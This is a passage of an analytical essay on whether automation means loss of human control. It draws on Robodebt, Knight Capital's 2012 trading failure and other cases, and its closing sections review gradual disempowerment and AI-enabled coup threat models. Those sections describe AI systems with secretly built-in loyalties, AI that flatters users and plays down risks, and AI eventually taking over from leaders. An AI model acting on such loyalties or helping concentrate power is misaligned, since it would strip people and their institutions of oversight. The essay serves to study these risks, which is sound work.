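Some officials recognised the flaw before the scheme began. In late 2014, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its lawyers about averaging income. They advised that it might not be consistent with the law, which required the department to use actual fortnightly income. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* describes a January 2015 draft email in which an official wrote that the proposal "fundamentally changes the assessment of income". Someone later toned down the wording.

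More warnings followed once the scheme was running.

| When | Who objected | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services | The proposal went to Cabinet without mentioning averaging and stated that it needed no new law |
| From early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer | Her warnings went unheeded, and she retired in July 2017 |
| January 2017 | Karen Harfield, the manager in charge of the rollout | Her superior refused to treat the problems as a major incident, by Harfield's account |
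| Several cases up to 2018 | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Human Services corrected those debts and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, an outside law firm | Social Services left its advice in draft and did not act on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers in a Federal Court case | Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser | The government conceded a second court case and stopped relying on averages alone in November |

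In February 2017, Taylor also emailed Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, alleging that Centrelink was effectively "stealing" from its customers, according to The Northern Daily Leader. The next month, Campbell told a Senate inquiry that the system should remain in operation (SBS News, 2017).

Under the old process, an officer who doubted a debt could ask the employer for details and close the case if the person owed nothing. If a tenth of the officers had refused to rely on averages, roughly a tenth of the debts might have stalled. Once software raised debts automatically, the same refusal would have stopped hardly any.

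But the scheme's first year shows that staff who must apply a bad rule as written can't protect people much better than software can. Staff applied the new method by hand to 100,000 discrepancies, but managers no longer expected them to get the facts from employers. Taylor began objecting during this period.

Unlike the staff, the tribunal could overturn a debt, and several of its members did so because an average couldn't prove what someone had earned. But the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers couldn't easily use them. Human Services should have referred these cases to Social Services, which could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal and obtained a clearer ruling. Instead, it followed each decision for the person concerned without applying the reasoning to other people's debts.

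Human Services tried much the same approach in court. It could cancel the debt of a person who sued and so remove the reason for a judge to rule on the method. This helped the few people who had the money or support to sue, while others continued to receive debts calculated the same way.

The Ombudsman could examine the method as a whole, but he relied heavily on information from the officials defending it. In his April 2017 report, he criticised the letters, the website and the lack of help for recipients, but concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. By that reasoning, the $5,525 debt in the example is also accurate, because the software correctly divided $26,000 by 26. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

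Glenn also rejected claims that the system had a 20% error rate. About 20% of people who received letters turned out to owe nothing, and he found a similar proportion under the old process. His correction is fair, but it doesn't show that the other debts were right. Many of the people charged had never replied, so nobody had compared their averaged income with their payslips.

### Who had control

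Ministers and senior officials could stop Robodebt, and its software did not prevent them from intervening. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) notes that Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements, then resumed it after the Ombudsman's report. In November 2019 a minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts from averages alone.

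Recipients and compliance officers lost influence under Robodebt. Recipients had to disprove a debt instead of answering an officer's questions before the department decided whether one existed. Officers lost much of their discretion, and the department needed fewer of them per case. This fits the argument that institutions respond to people partly because they need those people's work. Robodebt therefore looks like a concentration of control, in which automation made it easier for a small group to impose a rule on a very large number of people.

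It is less clear how much that group understood. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed, finding that he had good reason to trust his department's assurance, since the proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission and ministers worked mainly from short summaries.

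The anti-corruption body also cleared Campbell and two other officials of corruption. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had acted corruptly by intentionally misleading Social Services in 2015 about whether the scheme would use averaging, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had done so by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The body did not refer either of them for prosecution because important admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. A separate inquiry, which had a lower threshold than corruption, found that Campbell, her successor and ten other officials had breached the public service's code of conduct.

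There is decent evidence for the argument that nobody was really in control because nobody understood the whole system. When criticism peaked in early January 2017, the acting head of Human Services was a specialist in property and procurement, and the lawyers filling in for its chief counsel had no expertise in welfare law. Harfield, who had almost no experience of averaging, sent colleagues an explanation of it that other officials had drafted. The anti-corruption body described the compliance branch's ignorance of welfare law as "profound". The judge who approved the first settlement thought a massive blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

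But the method was simple enough for an outsider to understand. In January 2017, a Sydney Morning Herald article explained why dividing annual wages by 26 produced false debts. The lawyers, Taylor and the tribunal members had also seen the problem. Many people knew about the flaw, but they couldn't change the rule, and some officials kept information from those who could.

Senior officials could also have tested the method with little staff time. Human Services had legal powers to get wage details from employers. Checking 300 randomly chosen debts the old way, at ten hours each, would have taken 3,000 hours, less than two officers work in a year. A sample of that size would almost certainly have revealed a serious problem. Officials' ignorance is therefore weak evidence that they had lost control, since they could have found out what the system was doing and switched it off.

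### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including one that the government treats as a closing observation. Two deal directly with automated decisions. In the first, the Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework under which people can seek a review, departments explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts can examine the rules and algorithms. In the second, it proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use.

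The government accepted the other 56 recommendations fully or in principle. For these two, that commits it to consider reform but doesn't by itself create a new legal duty. Parliament made a narrower change when it amended the Privacy Act in 2024. From 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies any use of computer programs to make decisions that significantly affect people. Welfare recipients could then learn that software may be involved, but the amendments don't require anyone to check their payslips.

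Other reforms make it harder to start or defend a scheme like Robodebt. By February 2026 the government had introduced rules requiring departments to attach any legal advice about the need to change the law to new budget proposals. The anti-corruption body thought competent independent advice would very likely have stopped Robodebt from going ahead without new legislation. Officials also now have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman with investigations, and the Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission* announced more money for the Ombudsman's oversight.

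The government has also added staff. InDaily's *Centrelink staff boost after robodebt royal commission* (2023) reports a $228 million recruitment drive intended to shorten call waiting times and process claims faster. More staff should make it easier to report a mistake. The Royal Commission also recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and for managers to respond, since Taylor's case shows that an employee's warning can achieve little when managers are free to ignore it.

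These reforms did not prevent another failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examined software that cancelled job seekers' benefits, possibly unlawfully, after Parliament amended the law in 2022. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* quotes the Ombudsman's finding that officials unreasonably delayed carrying out a duty under the amendments for more than three years. The Ombudsman told all agencies to keep testing whether their automated decisions followed the law.

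## Knight Capital: trades sent without human review

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had only minutes to react when its software went wrong on 1 August 2012, whereas Robodebt ran for more than four years before ministers stopped it. In about 45 minutes, the firm made over 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 small customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million on the shares it had bought and sold by mistake. These figures come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

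Knight was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares throughout the day and earns a little on each trade. It handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Knight Capital Group (2012) reported 1,423 full-time employees at the end of 2011 and an average of 4.15 million US share trades a day that year. That is about 2,900 trades a day per employee, or one every eight seconds while the market was open.

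### How one missed server caused the trades

Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter added up the shares traded for each customer and stopped Power Peg when the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

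In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no setting on each order. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

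When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the server should have stopped after buying ten lots of 100, but it kept buying lots of 100 as fast as it could. On average, Knight made nearly 19,000 trades for each of the 212 customer orders.

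### 89,000 trades a minute

Knight made four million trades in 45 minutes, or about 89,000 a minute, more than eight times its usual rate. The firm ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74 companies, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

*Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reports that some Knight employees and exchange officials sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers in the minutes after trading began. According to a press report quoted on Slashdot, the exchange phoned at about 9:35 AM, five minutes after the opening, but Knight's traders and supervisors had trouble locating the fault. The unwanted shares were accumulating in an account that also held positions from other sources, which made them harder to trace.

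Knight's technology staff searched for the cause while the router was still making about 444,000 trades every five minutes. One attempted repair made the problem worse, because staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The table estimates what an earlier stop would have saved, assuming that trades and losses built up at a steady pace.

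| Router stopped after | Trades | Unwanted positions | Eventual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,500 | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | 444,000 | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | 4 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The real pace was uneven. Total trading on the exchange was only 12% above its recent average in the first minute and peaked at 9:58, so stopping early would probably have cost even less than the table shows.

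Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system. It also had a reason to hesitate, since market makers have to stay open unless there is a major error, according to Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012). But in 2011 Knight earned only about $140,000 in revenue per ten minutes of trading, while ten minutes of the fault cost roughly $100 million. Disconnecting on a fairly weak suspicion would have made sense, even if a false alarm had also driven away some customers.

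### Why more reviewers would not have helped

At ten seconds per trade, checking 4 million trades in 45 minutes would have taken about 14,800 people, more than ten times Knight's workforce. An ordinary day's trades would have needed about 1,800 reviewers, still more than the firm employed. Customers would also have gone elsewhere, because share prices can change while a reviewer is reading.

A reviewer with unlimited time might still have approved most of the trades, because they averaged about 100 shares each, a normal size. The fault became obvious only when someone compared a trade with the customer order behind it and saw that the order was already filled. Software can make this comparison almost instantly, and the SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

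A second technician could have prevented the failure by checking eight servers, which would have taken far less time than reviewing a day's trades. Knight's staff also had 89 minutes of warning before the market opened. From about 8:01 AM, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 automated emails that referred to the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

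### Limits that stop trading automatically

A trading firm can keep control without reviewing trades if it sets limits in advance and has software enforce them. The choice of limit matters, because several common ones would have missed Knight's fault.

| Control | What triggers it | Likely effect on Knight's trades |
|---|---|---|
| Price limit | An order far from the market price | Little, because most prices were close to the market at the time |
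| Order size limit | An unusually large order | None, because the orders were small |
| Comparison of orders in and out | More shares traded than the customer ordered | Stops the fault almost at once |
| Limit on repeated trades | The same strategy running too many times | Stops the fault within seconds if the limit is tight |
| Limit on total exposure | Positions larger than the firm can afford | Stops the fault within seconds or minutes, depending on the limit |
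| Pause in one company's shares | A sharp move in that share price | Stops trading in that company only |

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. At the average pace, the account would have passed this limit in less than a second. If the limit had then shut off the router, the loss would have been about $140,000. Even a $100 million limit connected to the router would have stopped it after about 40 seconds, with a loss of roughly $7 million.

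Knight relied on people watching a screen. Its main risk monitor sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were inaccurate on the morning of the erroneous trades. Yet Knight already had automatic shut-offs for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

Exchanges also limit trading by automatically pausing individual shares. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said these pauses had helped to contain the damage, according to the law firm CMS (2012). When the SEC was testing the idea in 2010, it explained that a pause gives other traders time to arrive and establish a reasonable price. But a pause in one company's shares does not stop a faulty router from trading all the others.

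A market-wide halt stops all share trading when the whole market falls steeply. It would have been a poor defence against Knight's error, because the firm bought some shares and sold others in similar amounts. Its purchases exceeded its sales by only about $350 million, so much of the effect on the overall market would have cancelled out.

### What the US and European rules require

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure, the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. The rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken or duplicated. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

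Knight had formally completed these steps. Its compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether others could send mistaken orders too.

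Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what the error had cost. Its shares lost about three quarters of their value in two days, based on the falls reported in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012). The firm needed emergency financing to survive and merged with a competitor, GETCO, the following year.

The European rules are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to:

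- set limits on orders, positions and the number of markets before an algorithm starts trading
- have a designated person review any important change to the live system
- block orders with extreme prices or sizes, and cap the number of messages sent to an exchange
- disable a strategy after a set number of repeated trades until a designated employee turns it back on
- generate an alert within five seconds of unexpected trading
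- be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality".

The second and fourth requirements fit Knight's failure especially well. Immediate cancellation would have helped less, since it can't undo completed trades or, by itself, stop a router from sending new orders. A companion regulation, reproduced by Better Regulation, requires exchanges to limit how many orders each member sends per second and to be able to suspend a member's access. An exchange can therefore intervene when a firm's own staff can't find the fault.

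Neither the US rule nor the European one sets dollar or euro amounts for the main limits. Firms have to choose figures that suit their business, and a careless choice can make a limit useless. For example, a $10 billion limit on total exposure would not have stopped Knight's router.

### Trading firms with much higher ratios

Revenue per employee tends to be high in the trading sector, but Knight's was low compared with that of today's most successful firms.

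| Firm | Revenue | Employees | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2011 | $1.4 billion | 1,423 | $990,000 |
| Optiver, 2025 | €4.6 billion | 2,233 | €2.0 million |
| Jane Street, 2025 | $39.6 billion | 3,500 | $11.3 million |
| XTX Markets, 2025 | $5.2 billion | About 250 | $21 million |

The Jane Street figures come from Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026), which reports that rising valuations of the firm's stakes in private companies have lifted its profits. According to Sen, a Reuters reporter, the firm's investments include Anthropic. Jane Street's ratio may therefore have risen partly because investors became more optimistic about a company it had invested in.

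The XTX figure is also uncertain. *XTX Markets Revenue Rises 43% to £3.93 Billion in 2025* (Chmiel, 2026) adds up the revenue of three British companies in the group, and eFinancialCareers' *Pay at XTX Markets rose modestly for most employees* converts the total to $5.21 billion. But the largest of the three earns its revenue by charging fees to the group's trading companies, so the total may count some money twice. The largest company's £3.02 billion alone is about $16 million for each of the group's roughly 250 employees, still about 16 times Knight's ratio.

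XTX Markets (2026) says that it trades over $250 billion a day, or about $1 billion per employee. Knight traded about $21 million a day in US shares per employee, though XTX also trades currencies and other assets. Optiver makes more than 10 million trades a day, or about 4,500 per employee, over 50% more than Knight did.

A high ratio is not enough on its own to cause a loss of control. Optiver and XTX have higher ratios than Knight had, yet Optiver has been in business for 40 years and XTX since 2015. Knight's own ratio was the same on 31 July as on 1 August, when for 45 minutes nobody at the firm could reliably correct or stop its router. Knight lost control because an installation was faulty and no limit was in place that could contain the fault.

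But a firm's long survival is only weak evidence that its limits are good. Knight had been in business for 17 years, and the broken version of Power Peg had been on its servers for seven of them without causing trouble. Even if XTX has had no serious failure in 11 years, that record alone is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to about 24% a year. A regulator would learn more by running a deliberately faulty program on a copy of the firm's system and timing how long the limits take to stop it.

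A firm can have good limits and still be controlled by one person. XTX's founder, Alex Gerko, owns about 75% of the group, so he has the final say over a firm that trades $250 billion a day.

### What preset limits cannot do

A preset limit works only if people can specify the harm in advance and measure it in time to stop it. Trading is unusually well suited to such limits because software can count dollars, shares and orders within a fraction of a second.

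A trading limit can be too tight. In April 2025, when tariffs unsettled the markets, XTX's average daily trading with clients on its European share platforms was 47% higher than its average for the year. A limit set 25% above normal volume would have shut the platforms on a typical day that month, when clients needed someone to trade with. People have to decide how much protection is worth such interruptions, and may have to revise the limits as markets change.

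Market manipulation is harder to prevent with limits. Suppose a trader uses software to place 50 orders to buy a company's shares, intending to cancel them all. Other traders see what looks like rising demand and pay more for the shares the first trader is selling. Every order may be within the limits on price, size and number, because the offence depends on the trader's intent.

The European regulation therefore relies on people for this part of the work. Firms must run software that flags suspicious patterns by the next trading day. Staff then investigate the alerts, and the firm reports suspicious cases to the authorities. Review coverage matters here too, since two investigators can't properly examine 1,000 alerts a day. Firms must also try to limit false alarms without missing real manipulation.

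Limits on a firm's exposure also mainly protect the firm. Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in 37 stocks while their prices moved by over 10%, and some other investors got worse prices as a result. A firm with more capital could set a higher limit and do more damage to others before reaching it.

Outside finance, the harm is often harder to measure. Cigna could have capped the claims it denied each day, and Australia could have capped its welfare debts. These caps would have reduced the damage from a bad rule, but they couldn't have identified which denials were wrong or which debts were false. Knight's losses appeared in its accounts within minutes, but it took seven months and an outside reviewer to establish that Cigna should have paid for one blood test.

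## When a rising ratio means lost control: the cases compared

Of the eight cases in the table, Knight is the only one in which an institution's own staff clearly wanted to stop an automated system and couldn't. Most of the coverage figures rest on guesses about how long a proper review takes.

| Case | Reach ratio | Why it was high | Review coverage | Could people stop the activity in time? | Who lost influence |
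|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index funds and Norway's fund | 2,569 proposals a year per member of BlackRock's voting team | Index investing and voting guidelines | At most 70%, at an hour per proposal | Yes, until the voting deadline | Savers whose shares BlackRock votes |
| Medvi | $200 million of sales per employee | Outsourcing, AI tools and strong demand | 6% of advertisements in a week, at 15 minutes each | Yes, but the founder acted late | Staff who might have objected, since Medvi hired almost none |
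| Companies with fewer managers | Up to 50 engineers per manager at Meta | Fewer layers of management | Unknown | Usually, if workers report problems | Middle managers |
| Anthropic | 6 agent hours per employee hour | Employees gave agents more work | 9% for engineers, if they had to read everything | Probably, since agents often wait for people | Junior engineers |
| Waymo | 43 cars per remote assistant | Software drives the cars | Very low, since assistants only answer questions | Only partly during the power cut | Emergency crews and other road users |
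| Cigna | 60,000 denials a month for one doctor | A list of diagnoses and batch signatures | 0.4%, at five minutes per denial | Yes, but managers kept the system | Patients and reviewing doctors |
| Robodebt | About 7,000 planned reviews a year per officer | Software averaged people's incomes | 2.5%, at ten hours per review | Yes, but ministers took four years | Recipients and compliance officers |
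| Knight Capital | 2,900 trades a day per employee | Automated order routing | Under 10% during the fault, at ten seconds per trade | No | Everyone at the firm, for 45 minutes |

The ratios have different units, so they can't rank the cases. Coverage is easier to compare because it is a share, but it doesn't predict who could stop the activity. Cigna could have switched its system off on any day, even though its coverage was far lower than Knight's would have been if all of Knight's staff had reviewed trades.

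### The inference in four steps

Someone who treats a rising ratio as a sign of lost control needs an argument along these lines:

1. The ratio rises because machines take over decisions.
2. There are then more decisions than people can examine.
3. Nothing else keeps those decisions in human hands.
4. So people have lost control.

The fourth statement follows from the first three. At best, a reach ratio offers some evidence for the first two. It contains no information about other means of control, such as preset limits, so it can't support the third.

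### Whether machines took over the decisions

Software clearly took over decisions at Waymo, where it drives the cars, and at Knight, where it sent the orders. Robodebt's software decided most cases without an official. Cigna's software only compared codes with a list that managers had approved, but the doctors added so little that this comparison settled nearly every claim.

In several cases, the ratio was high for other reasons. Norway's fund follows an index and holds the proceeds of decades of oil and gas sales. Medvi paid other companies for most of the medical and physical work. Meta planned to put more engineers under each manager, but those engineers make decisions of their own. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose largely because demand grew, although its agents also took over a lot of work.

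Machines can also take over decisions without changing the ratio. The hypothetical insurer that kept all 50 managers still had 20,000 claims per manager after software began settling most claims.

### Whether people could have examined them

Cigna, Robodebt and Knight all had far more decisions than their staff could examine, but for different reasons. Cigna would have needed about 83 full-time doctors to spend five minutes on each of its 300,000 denials. At $250,000 a year each, those doctors would have cost about $3.5 million over the two months. A large insurer can afford that, so examining so few denials was a financial choice.

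Proper review under Robodebt would have needed about 4,350 officers. At $100,000 each (a guess), they would have cost $435 million a year, more than the average of $340 million a year the government hoped to save from the whole package of measures. Review was therefore possible, but it would have removed the reason for the scheme. At Knight, no budget would have made review possible, because customers would not have waited for reviewers to read each trade.

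Nobody could examine every decision that Waymo's software makes while driving, and Waymo doesn't ask its assistants to try. BlackRock's voting team and managers with 50 direct reports may just about keep up. Anthropic's lawyers could read everything their agents write, but its engineers couldn't, and Medvi's two brothers couldn't have checked all their affiliates' advertisements by hand.

### What else kept people in control

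BlackRock has written guidelines, analysts who can override them and outside specialists who check a sample of votes. Norway's parliament and finance ministry can change the fund's rules. Medvi's founder could drop an affiliate whenever he liked. Meta's engineers can notice their own mistakes. Anthropic can withhold permissions from its agents and undo their changes to code.

Waymo suspended its service on the evening of the power cut, and California later barred its cars from freeways. Cigna's managers could edit their list, and Australian ministers eventually stopped Robodebt. Knight had never connected its $2 million limit to the router, so the first three statements were all true for 45 minutes. It was the only one of the eight cases where this happened, although Waymo came close while its cars stood in dark intersections.

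Robodebt and Cigna are harder to classify because the conclusion doesn't specify which people it means. Ministers and managers had control throughout and used it to keep the systems running, while a welfare recipient with a false debt had very little. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that concentrated power can do harm even when the technology works as its operators intend. But concentrated power alone doesn't show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone predicting either has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

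### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues offer such an explanation, and on their view a high ratio can matter even where an institution's leaders keep full control. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, quotes their six core claims, which amount to the following:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems now produce results that broadly suit people, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
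2. People keep these systems in line through explicit choices, such as voting and shopping, and also because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. As the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Failures spread from one system to another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for rules that make replacement easier.
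6. If many systems fail people together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently.

Competition is enough to make people lose control, even if the AI systems never rebel or cooperate with one another, because firms and governments that keep people in their decisions fall behind those that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on the citizens' work.

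The hypothetical insurer shows how this relates to the reach ratio. Before automation, 1,000 workers settled a million claims a year, so the firm lost 1,000 claims a year if one of them walked out. Afterwards it has 250 workers, or 4,000 claims per worker. Suppose the software settles 900,000 of those claims without help. The workers settle the other 100,000, so the firm loses only 400 claims a year if one of them walks out. The reach ratio has quadrupled, but the number of claims lost when a worker leaves has fallen by 60%.

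The ratio is an average, but workers' bargaining power depends on what an institution loses when they leave. One can rise while the other falls, so workers who appear highly productive may have little influence.

The cases only partly support this argument. Once Robodebt was automated, a refusal by its compliance officers would have achieved almost nothing. But in the scheme's first year, staff applied the rule by hand, and the department's need for them did not protect recipients either. Mowshowitz likewise accepts that dictatorships have often arisen in societies that depended on people's work, but adds that even dictators had to keep people alive and productive, and had to worry about rebellion.

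### Leaders who no longer need staff

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a more deliberate route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country has so far needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the plan can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do their work might obey every order. The paper focuses on AI workforces loyal to an institution's leaders, loyalties secretly built into AI systems, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

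*Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that such a takeover would be hard to reverse. If machines did all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would have no effect. A government run by AI could also preserve a dictator's values after the dictator died. The profile suggests training AI systems to obey the law, checking them for secret loyalties and giving legislatures and auditors access to the best ones.

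The same profile lists reasons for doubt. AI may never become capable enough to replace so many people. Those who have power now, including voters and the media in democracies, would try hard to keep it if they could see what was happening. A would-be dictator might also hesitate to depend on AI for fear it would turn on them.

80,000 Hours thinks concentration of power is worth preventing, although it considers the net effect on other dangers from AI unclear. Some people might welcome concentration because a company without competitors would have less reason to cut corners on safety, and a ruler who felt completely secure would have less reason to jail critics. 80,000 Hours replies that the race to become that company or ruler could make leaders take greater risks, and that a secure ruler would face no consequences for breaking promises.

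Several companies in the earlier cases already have few people at the top. One person owns Telegram and another owns about three quarters of XTX Markets. This is ordinary private ownership, and both companies still need staff who can resign. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument gives a reason to watch whether organizations continue to need such staff, particularly governments and armies.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

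Tom Davidson, first author of the paper on coups, is also one of the most detailed critics of Kulveit and colleagues. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would if alignment were solved, meaning that AI reliably pursued what its makers or users want. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

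His main economic point is that somebody receives the income even if nobody earns wages. If AI systems don't own property, all the income goes to the people who own companies and other capital, and governments can tax it. The result could be extremely unequal, but some humans would still be in charge.

Kulveit replied that this makes everyone more dependent on the state, which enforces property rights and collects the taxes. Davidson pointed out that people's property already depends completely on the state. Another reply, on Kulveit's behalf, was that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This is a strong response because it explains why the same dependence becomes more dangerous once people have no labour to sell.

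Kulveit also doubts that formal power will continue to mean real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Kulveit thinks presidents and chief executives could end up in a similar position, because AI systems would serve the institution rather than its nominal head. One commenter objected that the English kings' loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than gradual disempowerment, since Parliament's supporters executed one king and its allies drove out another.

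Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control when they could ask truthful AI advisers what was likely to happen. A defender of the original argument answered that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power before their AI takes over. Others would then have to make similar bargains to keep up. Cooperation would help all of them, but they might not agree on how to divide the gains.

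Davidson also tried to write the best case for the other side. In his scenario, around 20 AI companies compete for customers who increasingly prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. People come to believe that handing over control is admirable and ignore the minority who still use truthful systems. He found this more convincing than he expected, but still unlikely on such a scale.

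His most basic disagreement is about whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. Well-aligned AI could be wiser and less selfish than people, so keeping it out of decisions might be a mistake. Waymo is a modest example in his favour, since nobody reviews most of its cars' driving decisions and they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But California could still take those cars off its freeways, and a handover that nobody could reverse is much harder to justify.

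The economist Tyler Cowen, whose response Mowshowitz quotes, asks when humans were ever in control. He expects a future with many competing AI systems that people own and that keep one another in check. Mowshowitz answers that no single group was in charge, but human preferences still shaped events because every system needed people. He doesn't expect ownership to preserve that influence, since owners who stop to check their AI's decisions will lose to owners who let it act unchecked. That prediction depends on how much speed matters, which differs between a trading firm that can't wait for reviewers and a company like Cigna, which could have waited five minutes.

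### Resistance from voters, courts and regulators

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides toward disaster without much opposition, whereas Jedlička expects some people to organise against AI and others in its favour. These conflicts could slow or reverse the trend, but they might also be very disruptive, possibly before AI becomes capable enough to do what people fear.

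Voters can also resist by legal means. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. For example, they could ban it from critical sectors, or allow AI-run corporations to grow only if those corporations had a record of trustworthy behaviour. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that companies can use their profits to influence those votes.

The cases partly support Jedlička. A state agency took Waymo's cars off the freeways, and court cases ended Robodebt after years of staff warnings had failed. Patients sued Cigna, and reporters exposed Medvi's fake doctors. Workers did not end the activity in any of the eight cases by refusing to do it. This is evidence against labour being the main safeguard, though courts, regulators and newspapers also depend on human workers, and therefore on somebody wanting their labour.

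These corrections were slow. Robodebt lasted for years in a democracy with a free press and an independent Ombudsman. Even where opposition exists, it can come too late to help most of the people affected.

### Output per farm worker

American farming is the best evidence that a high ratio can simply mean higher productivity. Farms provided 32.6% of US employment in 1910 and 1.6% in 2017, according to the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service (2022). Between 1948 and 2017, farm output almost tripled while hours of farm labour fell by more than 80% (Wang, Hoppe and Hertz, *Labor productivity grew regardless of the labor input measure*, 2022). The department estimates that output per worker grew 16-fold over those years (reprinted in Western Livestock Journal, *US labor productivity per hours worked has grown*, 2022).

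Machines, chemicals and purchased services replaced much of the labour, so total inputs hardly changed. This makes it possible to split the increase:

output per worker = (output / total inputs) × (total inputs / workers)

Output per worker rose by a factor of about 16. Output per unit of input rose by a factor of about 2.9, so inputs per worker must have risen by a factor of about 5.6. Measured in logarithms, about 38% of the increase in output per worker came from getting more out of the same inputs and 62% from giving each worker more to work with.

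Few people would say that American farmers lost control of their farms as a result. A combine harvester does the work of many people with scythes, but the farmer still decides what to plant and when to sell. On a family farm the main worker is also the decision-maker, so nearly all the rise in output per decision-maker comes from output per worker. The farmer can see whether the machine has cut the wheat and can switch it off if it hasn't. The first step of the inference fails here because the machines took over physical work and left most decisions to people.

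But the official figures don't measure control. Many American chicken farmers would show excellent output per worker, even though a processing company owns their birds and supplies the feed. The number of farmers also fell, so fewer people now decide what happens on American farmland.

Most people who left farming found other employers who needed them. They lost their say over farms but gained some bargaining power in factories and offices. Kulveit and colleagues worry about machines that compete with people in almost every role at once, which would leave displaced workers without comparable work to move into. Farming is good evidence that one industry can automate without weakening people's influence over society, but it doesn't show what would happen if every industry did.

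### What the comparison leaves out

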